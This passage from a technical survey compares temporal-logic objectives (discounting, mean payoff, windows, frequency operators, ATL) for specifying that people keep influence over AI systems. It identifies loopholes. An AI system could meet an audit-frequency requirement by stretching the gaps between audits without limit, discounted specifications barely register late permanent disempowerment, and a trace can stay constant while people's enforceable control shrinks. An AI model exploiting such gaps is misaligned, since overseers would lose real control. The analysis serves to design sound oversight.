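3. T = −λ log₂ (sum over t of γ^t 2^(−ηP_t)), with η above 0

The parameter η determines how T treats uneven power. The next table compares three two-round histories with the same total power, using γ = 0.95.

| P in rounds 0 and 1 | Plain sum | η = −1 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, then 3 | 5.85 | 3.96 | 2.04 |
| 6, then 0 | 6.00 | 6.02 | 0.05 |
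| 0, then 6 | 5.70 | 5.95 | −0.02 |

A positive η ranks the even history far above the uneven ones, and a negative η ranks it below them. As η grows, the ranking of equally long histories depends increasingly on their worst rounds, so the third form lies between a sum and a minimum.

Heitzig and Potham's axioms already require the third form. A final round of unlimited power would make the first two expressions infinite, and its contribution vanishes only in the third. Heitzig and Potham nonetheless present this form as a choice, made to give an AI system a reason to even out human power over time.

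The same axiom makes scores misleading when histories differ in length. If unlimited power adds nothing, a history that has ended gets the same score as one in which everyone has unlimited power from then on. With η = 1 and γ = 0.95, a history in which one person keeps 3 bits of power for 100 rounds scores −1.31. If the person instead drops to 0 bits in round 1 and the model stops there, the score is −0.10, which is better. Repeating the final state until round 99 corrects the ranking by lowering the second score to −4.25. Users of the formula should therefore compare only histories of equal length.

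### Decline before recovery

The impatience axiom has the awkward consequence of ranking a slow loss of influence above the same history in reverse. The decline from full influence to 0.37 over rounds 0 to 99 has the same plain average as the reverse recovery, but discounting favours the decline because its good rounds come first. With weights scaled to add up to 1 over the hundred rounds, the decline scores 0.69 and the recovery 0.58 if γ is 0.99. If γ is 0.95, the scores are 0.84 and 0.45. Heitzig and Potham's third form gives the same order, since the axiom requires it.

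The axiom compares histories that have the same future, but a society that has just recovered usually has better prospects than one that has just declined. If each society stays for ever at the level it has reached in round 99, the recovery has the higher value with γ = 0.99, at 0.74 against 0.57. With γ = 0.95, the decline still has the higher value, at 0.84 against 0.46, because the rounds from 100 onward together have a weight of only 0.006.

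### Reasons to discount

A sum over endless time can be infinite, and two infinite totals are hard to compare. Discounting keeps the sum finite when every value is between 0 and 1.

The discount factor can also represent uncertainty about when the process ends. In *Discounting the Past* (2021), Dohmen and Trivedi interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the process stops in any given round. Round t then takes place with probability γ^t, and the scaled sum equals the expected influence in the last round. With γ = 0.99, the process lasts 100 rounds on average.

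A third reason to discount is that it makes values less sensitive to small errors in the model. Suppose one model has no risk of losing influence, and another has a one-in-a-million chance in each round of losing all of it permanently. No measurement could tell these models apart, but the expected value of undiscounted "always h" is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, where the loss is certain to happen eventually. With γ = 0.99, the values are 1 and 0.9999. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that, for discount factors below 1, small changes in a model's numbers cause only small changes in the value of a DCTL formula.

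### Late losses that hardly count

The last example also illustrates the main objection. Permanent disempowerment is certain in the second model, but it lowers the discounted sum by only 0.0001. More generally, a permanent total loss from round n lowers the sum by γ^n. With γ = 0.95, late loss therefore lowers it by 0.000035, while the single bad round of the brief lapse lowers it by 0.0038, about 110 times as much.

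When a specification only requires a formula's value to reach a threshold, a sufficiently distant loss has no effect on whether the specification is met. Nakagawa and Hasuo call the point beyond which nothing can change whether a formula reaches its threshold the *event horizon*. If a specification requires "always_w h" to be at least 0.9 and γ is 0.99, the horizon is round 230. From then on, people can permanently lose all influence without violating the specification. In *Formally Reasoning About Quality* (2016), Almagor, Boker and Kupferman contrast discounting with long-run averages, under which behavior in the distant future can have a strong effect if it persists.

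Whether the objection succeeds depends on what γ stands for. If the world has a 5% chance of ending in each round, for reasons outside the model, it makes sense to give little weight to rounds that will probably never happen. But anyone who uses this argument has to justify the 5% and avoid counting the same risk again in the model. If γ only expresses a preference for the present, the specification gives almost no weight to people in round 200, and those people could reasonably reject it.

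Under Heitzig and Potham's recursive formula, a loss of human power has less effect on the AI system's choice between actions the later it would happen. The system compares the actions' logarithmic scores, and each round of waiting adds a term to the sum inside the logarithm. This contradicts their argument that a delay subtracts the same constant from every score, which would leave the differences unchanged, and it weakens their claim that the approach discourages disempowerment "also in the far future". For one person with 3 bits of power, η = 1 and γ = 0.95, avoiding a permanent drop to 0 bits is worth 3 bits if the drop would happen now, but only 0.0004 bits if it would happen in round 200.

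A constraint in their appendix offers more protection by permitting an action only if the resulting future scores at least as well as keeping today's power for ever. Under the third form, a gain by someone who is already powerful adds so little to the score that it cannot offset some losses. For the person with 3 bits, no temporary gain can make up for a permanent drop to 0 bits that begins within the next 40 rounds if γ is 0.95, or within the next 206 if γ is 0.99. The protection weakens quickly for later drops. With γ = 0.95, a gain of 0.0004 bits until round 200 is enough to permit a total loss from then on.

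Another partial answer is to re-evaluate the discounted sum in every round and require it to stay above 0.5. Late loss then violates the requirement in round 132 if γ is 0.99 and in round 187 if γ is 0.95. That gives 68 or 13 rounds of warning, provided that the model predicts the loss. With the other mechanism, re-evaluating in every round removes the discount. If w(0) = 1, "always always_w h" equals the lowest value of h, because each round gets full weight in the evaluation that starts there.

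### Slower discounting

The function γ^t becomes negligible quickly because it shrinks by the same proportion in every round. LTL^disc also allows functions that shrink more slowly. One is 1/(t + 1), which has a long tail but drops so steeply at first that it does not exceed 0.99^t until round 644. A stretched version, 100/(t + 100), is more useful here. Its weight is 0.67 in round 50, 0.33 in round 200 and still 0.09 in round 1,000. A permanent total loss from round 1,000 then lowers the value of "always_w h" by 0.09, compared with 0.00004 under 0.99^t.

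A similar change works for sums. If round t has the weight 100/((t + 100)(t + 101)), the weights add up to 1, and the rounds from n onward have a combined weight of 100/(n + 100). Late loss scores 0.67, steady erosion 0.40, constant partial influence 0.60 and the brief lapse 0.996. The order is the same as with γ = 0.99, but late loss lowers the score from 1 by two and a half times as much.

For sums, discounting more slowly than exponentially can rule out simple optimal strategies. Chatterjee, Doyen and Singh (2011), in *On Memoryless Quantitative Objectives*, study games in which one player tries to raise a weighted average and the other tries to lower it. With exponential weights, both players always have an optimal strategy that is *memoryless*, meaning that it depends only on the current state. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that no other weights with a finite sum have this property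 in every game.

For example, suppose people in round 0 must choose between one round without influence now and two such rounds 60 rounds later. With the slower weights, the loss is 0.0099 for the single round and 0.0077 for the two later rounds, so postponing is better. If the same choice arises in round 1,000, the losses are 0.00008 and 0.00015, so postponing is worse. The best decision therefore depends on how many rounds have passed. People could avoid this by restarting the weights in every round, but then they would plan in round 0 to accept the single bad round in round 1,000, and would postpone it when it arrived. With γ = 0.99, they would accept the single bad round in both round 0 and round 1,000.

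If the weights have an infinite sum, as with 1/(t + 1), the average no longer discounts the future. Any fixed number of early rounds eventually loses all its weight, so late loss scores 0.

### Discounting towards another value

Almagor and colleagues describe their discounting as pessimistic or impatient, because the value of a future event tends to 0. They therefore add an operator whose values tend to another number, z. Their example is a tool that tidies up a disk when the computer is otherwise idle. With z = 1/2, the value is above 1/2 if the tool ever runs and 1/2 if it never does.

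The description fits "eventually". For "always", negation reverses the tendency, so ordinary discounting assumes that the distant future is fine, which is especially unsuitable in a specification against losing influence. With z = 1/2, discounted "always h" becomes the minimum of γ^t h_t + (1 − γ^t)/2 over all rounds t, or the greatest lower bound if there is no minimum. If γ is 0.99, its value is 0.44 for steady erosion, 0.20 for the brief lapse, 0.43 for late loss and 0.50 for constant partial influence.

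This ranks constant partial influence first but doesn't make late losses count for more. Even full influence forever scores only 0.5, since the terms tend to that value. A permanent total loss from round n scores (1 − γ^n)/2, so the loss lowers the score by γ^n/2, half as much as before. The operator changes what we assume about the distant future, but the weight given to evidence about it still tends to zero.

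### Giving recent rounds the most weight

Almagor and colleagues also add a discounted "since", which mirrors "until" but applies to past rounds. Its version of "always" is the minimum, over all rounds so far, of 1 − shortfall × w(age), where age is the number of rounds since then. With γ = 0.99, the brief lapse lowers this value to 0 in round 50, after which it recovers to 0.395 by round 100 and 0.78 by round 200. Late loss lowers it to 0 in round 200, and it stays there.

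Dohmen and Trivedi study the corresponding sum, in which the value from k rounds ago has weight γ^k. They compare it to a politician's popularity, which depends mostly on what the public remembers, and they interpret γ as the rate at which an evaluator "forgets or forgives". Dividing the sum by the total weight so far gives a recency-weighted average. A monitor can compute this average without storing the history, because it can update the sum each round by multiplying it by γ and adding the new h.

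This average ranks recovery above decline. In round 99, with γ = 0.95, the decline from 1 to 0.37 scores 0.45 and the recovery scores 0.84, exactly the reverse of their forward-looking scores.

The discounted average is less suitable as a baseline for an alarm. Under steady erosion with γ = 0.95, the average falls along with h and is never more than 24% above it. An alarm that goes off when h drops below 80% of this average would never go off during the decline, because that requires the average to be more than 25% above h. A monitor that discounts the past therefore also needs a history variable such as m, the highest value of h so far.

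On an infinite trace, the recency-weighted average may never settle. If influence alternates between 1 and 0 and γ is 0.95, the average ends up switching between 0.51 and 0.49. Dohmen and Trivedi therefore use the lower limit, the lowest level that the average keeps returning to or approaching. That limit is 0 for steady erosion and late loss, 1 for the brief lapse and 0.6 for constant partial influence, whatever the value of γ. Late loss is no longer negligible, but a loss in round 200 scores the same as one in round two million.

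The lower limit also reflects crises that keep recurring, however rarely. Suppose influence is full except during total collapses, which last 50 rounds each and occur further and further apart. With γ = 0.95, the average drops to about 0.08 by the end of each collapse, so the history scores about 0.08 even though the share of bad rounds keeps shrinking.

Combining the two directions gives the same ranking of histories as discounting the future alone, so late losses are again negligible. Dohmen and Trivedi show that if we compute the past-looking sum in every round and then discount those sums into the future with a factor λ, the result is the ordinary discounted sum divided by 1 − γλ. Likewise, the long-run average of the past-looking sums is the ordinary long-run average divided by 1 − γ.

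There is no such shortcut for the lower limit. Dohmen and Trivedi prove that an optimal strategy in games with this objective may need unbounded memory, and they propose fixed-length sliding windows as an approximation.

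## Long-run averages and mean-payoff objectives

Any discount factor gives some rounds more weight than others, and changing the factor changes the ranking of the test histories. A long-run average counts every round equally, so it doesn't require choosing a discount factor. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, describe the long-run average as useful when a problem has no natural discount factor or its value is unknown.

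### Lower and upper limits

The *mean payoff* of an influence signal is the limit of its running averages, (h_0 + h_1 + … + h_{n−1})/n, as n grows. This limit doesn't always exist. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives an example with blocks that double in length. If people have full influence for 1 round, none for 2, full influence for 4, none for 8, and so on, the running average is exactly 1/3 at the end of every block without influence (1/3, 5/15, 21/63). At the end of the blocks with full influence it is 1, 5/7, 21/31 and so on, which tends to 2/3. The average therefore keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. If each block were ten times as long as the last, it would swing between about 1/11 and 10/11.

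Here 1/3 is the *lower limit* of the running averages and 2/3 is the *upper limit*. If the lower limit is at least 0.6, the running average eventually stays above any given number below 0.6, such as 0.599. If only the upper limit is at least 0.6, the average only has to keep returning to about that level, and people could have no influence for longer and longer stretches in between. A specification that protects influence should therefore use the lower limit. Najib (2026) also uses the lower limit in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, a logic for what a coalition can enforce. For a quantity that should stay low, such as the share of decisions that AI systems make, the upper limit is the cautious choice.

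All four test histories have running averages that converge.

| History | Average of 100 rounds | Average of 1,000 rounds | Average of 10,000 rounds | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady erosion | 0.634 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Brief lapse | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| Late loss | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Constant partial influence | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In steady erosion, h sums to 100 over the infinite history, so its average over the first n rounds is at most 100/n.

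Discounting gives the same four values if the evaluation starts late enough. Hutter considers the discounted average of all rounds from round k onward and lets k grow. For any weights that never increase and have a finite sum, the limit of this average equals the limit of the running averages if both limits exist. The discount factor changed the ranking of the test histories only because the evaluation started in round 0.

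### Prefix independence

Mean payoff is *prefix-independent*, meaning that changing finitely many initial rounds does not affect it. If k rounds change, the average of the first n rounds changes by at most k/n, which tends to zero as n grows. According to *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023), the lower and upper long-run averages have this property, but the minimum, the maximum and the discounted sum do not.

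The advantage of mean payoff is that no early stretch of influence can make up for a permanent loss. Late loss barely lowered the discounted sum with a factor of 0.95, but its mean payoff is 0, and would still be 0 if the loss came in round two million. Mean payoff also ranks recovery above decline. If each society stays for ever at the level it reached in round 99, the decline from 1 to 0.37 scores 0.37 and the reverse recovery scores 1.

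The drawback of a long-run average is that it doesn't show when influence was lost or how fast. A steady erosion of 0.4% per round and a permanent total loss tomorrow both score 0. Temporary losses don't affect the average, however long they last, so a million rounds without influence followed by a permanent full recovery score 1.

This means that delaying a repair by any finite number of rounds does not in itself lower the mean payoff. Suppose people have lost their influence and can restore it once, and a restoration in round k brings it permanently to 1 − 1/(k + 1). Waiting one more round always raises the mean payoff, but people who wait forever get 0. Hutter uses a similar example to show that an agent with an infinite horizon may never act. With finitely many states and a single decision-maker, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Even then, restoring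 influence in round 1 gives the same mean payoff as restoring it to the same level in round 1,000,000.

Infinitely many bad rounds can also leave the mean payoff unchanged if they become rare enough. Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal Specifications with Accumulative Values*, prove that inserting the same finite stretch at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on leaves the lower and upper limits of the running average unchanged. Suppose each stretch is a total collapse lasting 50 rounds, and influence is full the rest of the time. The first million rounds contain about 20 collapses, so about 0.1% of those rounds are bad, and the mean payoff over the whole history is 1. The lower limit of the recency-weighted average was about 0.08 for a history of this kind.

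The long-run average is the same whichever round it is computed from, as Boker and colleagues point out, so "always, the mean payoff is at least 0.6" means the same with or without "always". Re-evaluating the formula in every round therefore has no effect, though it made discounted sums more useful.

### Why the final cycles determine the value

A small model with five states shows what mean payoff measures.

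| State | h | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | 1 | Full control, Trial |
| Trial | 0.8 | Full control, Delegation |
| Delegation | 0.4 | Review, Automation |
| Review | 0.7 | Delegation |
| Automation | 0 | Automation |

The model has only five states, so an infinite trace must repeat states and consists almost entirely of cycles. Reading the trace from the start and removing a cycle whenever a state repeats leaves at most five rounds at any time. These leftover rounds can change the average of the first n rounds by at most 5/n.

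The model has four simple cycles. Staying in Full control averages 1, alternating between Full control and Trial averages 0.9, alternating between Delegation and Review averages 0.55, and staying in Automation averages 0. A trace that enters Delegation cannot return to Full control or Trial, so its mean payoff is either 0.55 or 0, however long it first spent in Full control. A trace that never enters Delegation has a mean payoff between 0.9 and 1.

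Mean payoff therefore measures the regime in which a trace ends. The decline from Full control through Trial and Delegation to Automation happens between cycles, so it has no weight. Adding a hundred intermediate states of slowly falling influence to the model would not change the value.

If the transitions have probabilities, the trace almost surely ends in a set of states that it cannot leave and keeps revisiting. In *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt and Krčál (2015) compute long-run frequencies for such models, called Markov chains, from these final sets alone. If every transition in the table has a positive probability, the only such set is Automation, and the mean payoff is 0 on almost every trace. If the step from Delegation to Automation has probability zero and the others are positive, the mean payoff is 0.55. An error of one in a billion in the estimate of that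 probability can therefore change the mean payoff from 0.55 to 0. Discounting was much less sensitive to such errors.

### Four formulas that register temporary losses

Several related objectives keep the idea of an average or a total but apply it to finite stretches. The following formulas illustrate four of them:

- *Running average*: in every round, the average of h so far is at least 0.6.
- *Capped balance*: a balance starts at 10, changes by h − 0.6 each round without ever exceeding 10, and never falls below 0.
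- *Window*: from every round, the average of h reaches 0.6 within ten rounds.
- *Past frequency*: in every round, h was at least 0.5 in at least 90% of the earlier rounds.

The table gives the first round in which each history violates a formula. A history violates the window formula in the tenth and last round of the first window whose average is below 0.6.

| History | Running average | Capped balance | Window | Past frequency |
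|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady erosion | 113 | 115 | 60 | 77 |
| Erosion that levels off at 0.5 | 496 | 344 | 170 | never |
| Brief lapse | never | never | never | never |
| Late loss | 333 | 216 | 209 | 223 |
| Total loss from round 2,000 | 3,333 | 2,016 | 2,009 | 2,223 |
| Constant partial influence | never | never | never | never |

All four formulas distinguish steady erosion and late loss from the brief lapse and constant partial influence. They differ in how quickly they do so and in whether a long earlier period of high influence delays them.

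### Running sums and averages

Boker and colleagues add the assertions Sum(v) ≥ c and Avg(v) ≥ c to temporal logics, where the sum and average are taken over the values of v from the start of the trace up to the current round. One of their examples requires that a system's outputs have always been at least 95% correct so far and that its total energy has never been negative. The accumulated shortfall S, introduced earlier as a history variable, is also a running sum. The two assertions are interchangeable, because Avg(h) ≥ 0.6 holds exactly when Sum(h − 0.6) ≥ 0.

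The running average reflects when a loss happens, but early surpluses delay its response, as they do for any plain average. After n rounds of full influence, a total loss must last about 0.67n rounds before the average falls below 0.6.

A refinement called *controlled accumulation* lets us choose which rounds to add up and what to divide by. Boker and colleagues use it for the average waiting time between a request and its grant. For influence, we could divide the number of rounds with h below 0.5 by the number of separate dips below that level, and require that the average dip so far has lasted at most five rounds. Steady erosion violates this in round 74 and late loss in round 205, each in the sixth round of its only dip. The brief lapse satisfies it. Constant partial influence has no dips, so the average is undefined and the formula needs an exception.

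Earlier short dips can still mask a new, longer one in the average. If a society has had a hundred dips of one round each, a permanent loss has to last 406 rounds before the average dip length exceeds five.

An algorithm can check some combinations of these assertions with temporal operators but not others. It can check formulas that combine long-run averages with "always", "eventually" and "until". In another example by Boker and colleagues, a system is happy if every wish eventually comes true or if the long-run averages of income and pleasure are both positive.

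### Keeping a balance above zero

An *energy objective* treats the signal like a battery's charge, which starts at a credit c, changes by a weight in every round, and must never fall below zero. Unlike mean payoff, this objective is not prefix-independent, as *Fair Quantitative Games* (2025) notes, because a single drop below zero violates it permanently.

With the weight h − 0.6, a credit of 0 gives exactly the running-average formula. A positive credit allows for a bad start. If people had no influence in round 0 and full influence afterwards, the running average would fall below 0.6 at once, but a credit of 0.6 would be enough. No credit is large enough for steady erosion or late loss, because both eventually use up 0.6, or almost 0.6, of the credit in every round.

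*Quantitative Strategy Templates* (2025) distinguishes problems with a fixed credit from problems where the question is only whether some finite credit is enough. In the second kind, each starting state has a smallest sufficient credit, which may be infinite. Suppose people choose the transitions in the five-state model and h must average 0.9, so the weight is h − 0.9. They need no credit in Full control, since they can stay there. In Trial they need 0.1 to cover one round at 0.8 before returning to Full control. In Delegation the smallest sufficient credit is infinite, which marks the point of no return.

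In a game on a finite graph, some amount of credit is enough exactly when the player can keep the mean payoff, or long-run average, at the threshold. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2013) explain in *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows* that a player who can do this can do it by allowing only cycles that don't lose anything, so the total can fall only by a limited amount between cycles.

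On a single trace outside such a model, the two can differ. If h is 0.6 − 0.1/(t + 1) in round t, the mean payoff is 0.6, but the shortfalls below 0.6 add up without limit. A credit of 1 would last about 12,000 rounds, and any finite credit would eventually run out.

The cap in the example formula removes most of the benefit of early surpluses. Without it, a credit of 10 would grow to 90 by the end of round 199, and a total loss starting in round 200 would not overdraw the balance until round 350. With the cap, a total loss overdraws a full balance in its seventeenth round, whether it starts in round 200 or round 2,000. Unlike S, the capped balance also has a rule for forgiving old shortfalls, because later surpluses refill it. Someone has to choose the size of the cap, which determines how much loss people must be able to absorb at once.

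### A good average within bounded time

Long-run averages allow bad stretches of any length. Suppose people have full influence for 1 round, none for 2, full influence for 3, none for 4, and so on. This example, also Hutter's, has a mean payoff of 1/2, the same as if influence alternated between full and none every round, even though each stretch without influence is longer than the last.

*Window mean payoff* excludes such histories. Chatterjee and colleagues define a window as opening in a round where the value is below the threshold and closing as soon as the average since then reaches it. Every window must close within a set number of rounds. Their motivating example is a server that handles several types of request and should show a fair balance between them within a reasonable time, not just in the limit.

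With a threshold of 0.4, windows in the alternating history close within two rounds, but those in the history with growing blocks take longer and longer to close, so no maximum length is sufficient. *Stochastic Window Mean-Payoff Games* (2023) describes the objective as a conservative approximation of mean payoff, because a trace whose windows all close in time has a mean payoff at or above the threshold, but a trace can reach that mean payoff without all its windows closing in time.

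A surplus from before a window opens doesn't count towards closing it, so the window formula is the fastest in the table at detecting total losses. In the brief lapse, the window that opens in round 50 has averages of 0, 0.5 and 0.67, so it closes in its third round. If a total collapse lasts L rounds and full influence follows, the average takes 2.5L rounds to reach 0.6. A maximum of ten rounds therefore permits collapses of up to four rounds. Permitting the 50-round collapses that left the mean payoff at 1 would require a maximum of 125 rounds.

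A monitor only has to track the oldest open window, because when that window closes, every window that opened inside it has closed too. The rounds in the oldest window before a later one opened averaged below the threshold, so the remaining rounds must have averaged above it.

Chatterjee and colleagues also define a prefix-independent version, in which windows must close in time only from some round onward. It accepts the brief lapse even with a maximum window length of one round, and it rejects steady erosion and late loss. But it also accepts any finite period of disempowerment, so the stricter version is better for people who might live through such a period.

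### How often a condition holds

Frequency operators count the rounds in which a formula holds instead of adding up values. Forejt and Krčál write G^p φ for "φ holds in at least a share p of rounds in the long run", where the long-run share is again a lower limit. The formula G^0.9 (h ≥ 0.5) is true for the brief lapse and constant partial influence, where the share is 1, and false for steady erosion and late loss, where it is 0. It is also true for erosion that levels off at 0.5, because h never falls below the threshold.

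The condition φ can be a temporal formula, such as "if h is below 0.5, it recovers within ten rounds". The operator is therefore more expressive than an average of h, but it is still prefix-independent. Forejt and Krčál show how a controller can exploit this, using the example of a network service that must go into maintenance infinitely often and yet answer queries with a long-run frequency of 1. The service can meet both requirements by going into maintenance less and less often. Similarly, if a specification required infinitely many human audits of an AI system and uninterrupted service with frequency 1, the system could comply by letting the gaps between audits grow without limit.

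A frequency can also mislead if some rounds matter more than others. Suppose one round in twenty involves a major decision, and people have no influence in those rounds but full influence in all others. G^0.95 (h ≥ 0.5) is still true. *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking* (2011) has a conditional operator for such cases, which gives the share of rounds satisfying one formula among those satisfying another. In this example, the share of major-decision rounds with h at least 0.5 is 0.

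Other operators count over finite stretches. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn (2020), in *"Most of" leads to undecidability*, study a past-majority operator, which is true if a formula held in at least half of the earlier rounds. The past-frequency formula in the table raises the share to 90%. Like a running average, it reacts more slowly the longer the good past has been. A one-round lapse in any of rounds 0 to 8 violates it, but one in round 50 does not.

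*Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"* (Bollig, Decker and Leucker, 2020) relaxes "until" in a similar way. "φ until ψ" with a frequency of 0.9 is true if ψ holds in some round and φ held in at least 90% of the rounds before that round. The formula could express that people keep at least half their influence in at least 90% of rounds until a safeguard takes effect. In steady erosion, this is true if the safeguard takes effect in round 76 or earlier.

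For traces with a fixed end, *A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Finite Series of Events* (Antonelli, Buda and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a target that the trace currently misses from one that it can no longer reach. In its example, an image generator should depict three men and three women in six pictures of engineers. A balanced series is still possible after three pictures of men but becomes impossible after a fourth.

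The monitor for cumulative-time STL makes the same distinction when it reports a violation before the window ends. Antonelli and colleagues also compute the probability of success while success is still possible. By the end of round 78, steady erosion has 69 rounds in which h is at least 0.5, so to reach a target of 90 such rounds out of 100, all 21 remaining rounds would have to meet that threshold. If each had an independent 90% chance of meeting it, the probability of success would be 11%.

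## Graded statements about what people can still bring about

A trace records what happens, but not what people could have changed. Suppose a town's hospital stays open for fifty years. In one version, residents could have closed it at any election. In another, an AI system runs the budget and keeps the hospital open for its own reasons. The predicate "the hospital is open" is true in every round of both versions, so any formula about that predicate has the same value on both traces. With measures such as Oberman's guaranteed value, we capture the difference by computing what people could do and storing the result in h. We can instead express that ability in the formula itself.

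### What a coalition can enforce

*Alternating-time temporal logic*, or ATL, takes this second route. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced it in *Alternating-time temporal logic* (2002). Its models are games in which all agents choose their actions simultaneously in each round, and these actions and the current state determine the next state. A *strategy* is a rule that gives an agent's action after every possible history. Once a coalition C has fixed its strategies, many traces may still be possible, because the other agents can act as they like. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ is true in a state if C has strategies that make ψ true on all of these traces.

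In the earlier five-seat committee, "⟨⟨people⟩⟩ the motion passes next round" is true if people hold three seats and false if they hold two. A coalition may be unable to enforce an outcome even when its opponents can't prevent it. Suppose a person and an AI system each pick heads or tails, and a motion passes if the picks match. The person has no strategy that ensures a match, and the AI system has none that ensures a mismatch.

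Nesting the modality separates two requirements that are easy to confuse:

- ⟨⟨people⟩⟩ always ⟨⟨people⟩⟩ (the system is off next round)
- ⟨⟨nobody⟩⟩ always ⟨⟨people⟩⟩ (the system is off next round)

The first formula is true if people can act so that they always remain able to switch the system off. The second is true only if they remain able to do so whatever anyone does, themselves included. A society that is about to give up its off switch voluntarily can still satisfy the first formula. Since gradual disempowerment could consist largely of voluntary steps, only the second formula rules it out. The second formula holds only if people cannot give the switch away.

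Alur and colleagues showed that an algorithm can check an ATL formula in time proportional to the size of the game and the length of the formula. A larger logic, ATL*, allows any temporal formula after the modality and takes far longer to check. Checking a formula in either logic produces a yes-or-no answer, while later logics use graded answers, defined in different ways.

### One strategy for a goal and an average

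Najib adds a mean-payoff threshold to the modality of ATL*. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩[mp(h) ≥ q] ψ is true if C has a single joint strategy that, whatever the other agents do, makes ψ true and keeps the long-run average of h at or above q. With people as the coalition and AI systems among the other agents, an example is

⟨⟨people⟩⟩[mp(h) ≥ 0.6] (always, if someone requests an audit, an audit eventually takes place).

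Having one strategy that achieves both goals is a stronger condition than being able to enforce each goal separately. Najib proves this with a three-state game, which we retell here as a city's choice of power grid. Residents choose permanently between an automated grid that never fails but leaves them no influence, and a manual grid that gives them full influence but has blackouts. They can enforce "no blackouts ever" or an average influence of 1, but not both together. Checking the two goals separately would therefore make the residents' position look better than it is.

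Najib's main example is a warehouse where two robots carry pallets from a left and a right loading bay, each of which feeds its own production line. The robots must choose the same bay to make a delivery, and each delivery earns 4 for that bay's line. If they choose different bays, or if other traffic blocks the aisle, they spend a round in a recovery state and each line loses 1. The aisle is always clear after a recovery, so traffic can delay each delivery only once.

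If the robots alternate between the bays and the traffic blocks them whenever it can, six rounds contain two recoveries and one delivery from each bay, so each line earns 4 − 2 = 2, an average of 1/3. No strategy guarantees both lines a higher average, because each delivery comes after a recovery. Together, the recovery and delivery take at least three rounds and add at most 4 − 2 = 2 to the combined earnings, so the combined average is at most 2/3. If the traffic never blocked the aisle, each line would average 1.

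The same game could describe two ministries that must agree on which of two areas of AI policy to revise next, while AI systems that handle the paperwork can delay each revision once. The ministries can guarantee a value of 1/3 in each area, although they get 1 if the AI systems cooperate.

A formula can also set a threshold for each of several signals, such as each person's influence, so it can be false in a world where some people have full influence and others have none.

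### Memory and computing time

The warehouse robots need a little memory because they have to know which bay they served last. Najib uses a game with two states, worth 0 and 1 per round, to show how the memory requirement can grow. A single player can stay or switch in each round and must return to the state worth 0 infinitely often. That state might represent an audit that suspends normal decision-making for a round.

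A memoryless strategy averages at most 1/2, because it makes the same choice whenever it is in the same state. A strategy that counts to b can hold one audit every b rounds and average 1 − 1/b. Any strategy with this average needs at least b/2 memory states. An average of exactly 1 requires unlimited memory, because the gaps between audits must grow forever. Forejt and Krčál found the same loophole with maintenance breaks.

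For a single average, finite memory is enough for every threshold strictly below the best one that the coalition can enforce. An institution with finite written procedures can therefore enforce all the same thresholds, except possibly the best one itself.

The next table shows how hard it is to check formulas for each of the three kinds of strategy. NP-complete and coNP-complete problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard, and 2EXPTIME-complete problems can take time that grows as an exponential of an exponential.

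| Formula | Memoryless | Finite memory | Unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal goal and one average | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Temporal goal and several averages | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | open |
| Several averages only | NP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

ATL* without averages is already 2EXPTIME-complete, so adding one average doesn't raise the worst-case complexity class. The high complexity comes mainly from translating the temporal goal into an automaton, and simple goals such as "always p" avoid it.

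Each formula contains a fixed threshold, as in "people can enforce more than 0.6", but an algorithm can find the highest enforceable average to any accuracy by repeatedly halving the range of thresholds. The logic can't compare the averages of two strategies, so it has no direct way to express "people could enforce more than they are getting now" when the present average isn't known in advance.

### A constant trace and a shrinking guarantee

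In the following game, everything that people observe stays the same while the average they can enforce falls.

A country has ten public departments. In each round, people either keep the departments they run or hand one over to AI systems, and they can't take any back. Departments run by people always decide as people wish. The AI systems choose in each round whether their departments follow people's wishes or ignore them. Let w be the share of departments whose decisions match people's wishes.

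People start with all ten departments and hand over one per round, and the AI systems always follow their wishes. The observed trace therefore has w = 1 in every round, so every floor, average and discounted sum of w is at its maximum.

If people run n departments, the highest long-run average of w they can enforce is n/10. They can guarantee this average by keeping those departments, and the AI systems can prevent a higher one by ignoring people in the others. The enforceable average is therefore 1 in round 0, 0.5 in round 5, and 0 from round 10 onward.

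Whether people can enforce a given average depends only on the current state, so we can treat the ability as a state predicate. For example, "people can enforce an average of at least 0.6" is true in rounds 0 to 4 and false afterwards. We could also use the enforceable average as the influence signal h and apply any of the earlier logics to it.

The even decline depends on the handovers being irreversible. Suppose instead that people can take back one department per round, but only while they still run at least three, because they need experienced staff to train new ones. The enforceable average then stays at 1 through round 7, when people run three departments, because recovery takes finitely many rounds and these don't affect a long-run average. It drops to 0.2 in round 8, so it shows exactly when full recovery becomes impossible but does not decline beforehand.

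### Guarantees that weaken in steps

In *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2023), Murano, Neider and Zimmermann replace true and false with five truth values, which represent degrees to which "always p" can hold. The examples in the table use "h is at least 0.5" as p.

| Value | Rounds in which p holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | all | Constant partial influence |
| 0111 | all but finitely many | Brief lapse |
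| 0011 | infinitely many | Alternating between 1 and 0 |
| 0001 | at least one | Steady erosion, late loss |
| 0000 | none | Constant influence of 0.4 |

The value of ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ always p is the highest of these values that C can enforce. Predicates themselves remain either true or false. Murano and colleagues chose this design because it is often hard to assign meaningful degrees to basic statements. This difficulty also applies to statements about human influence.

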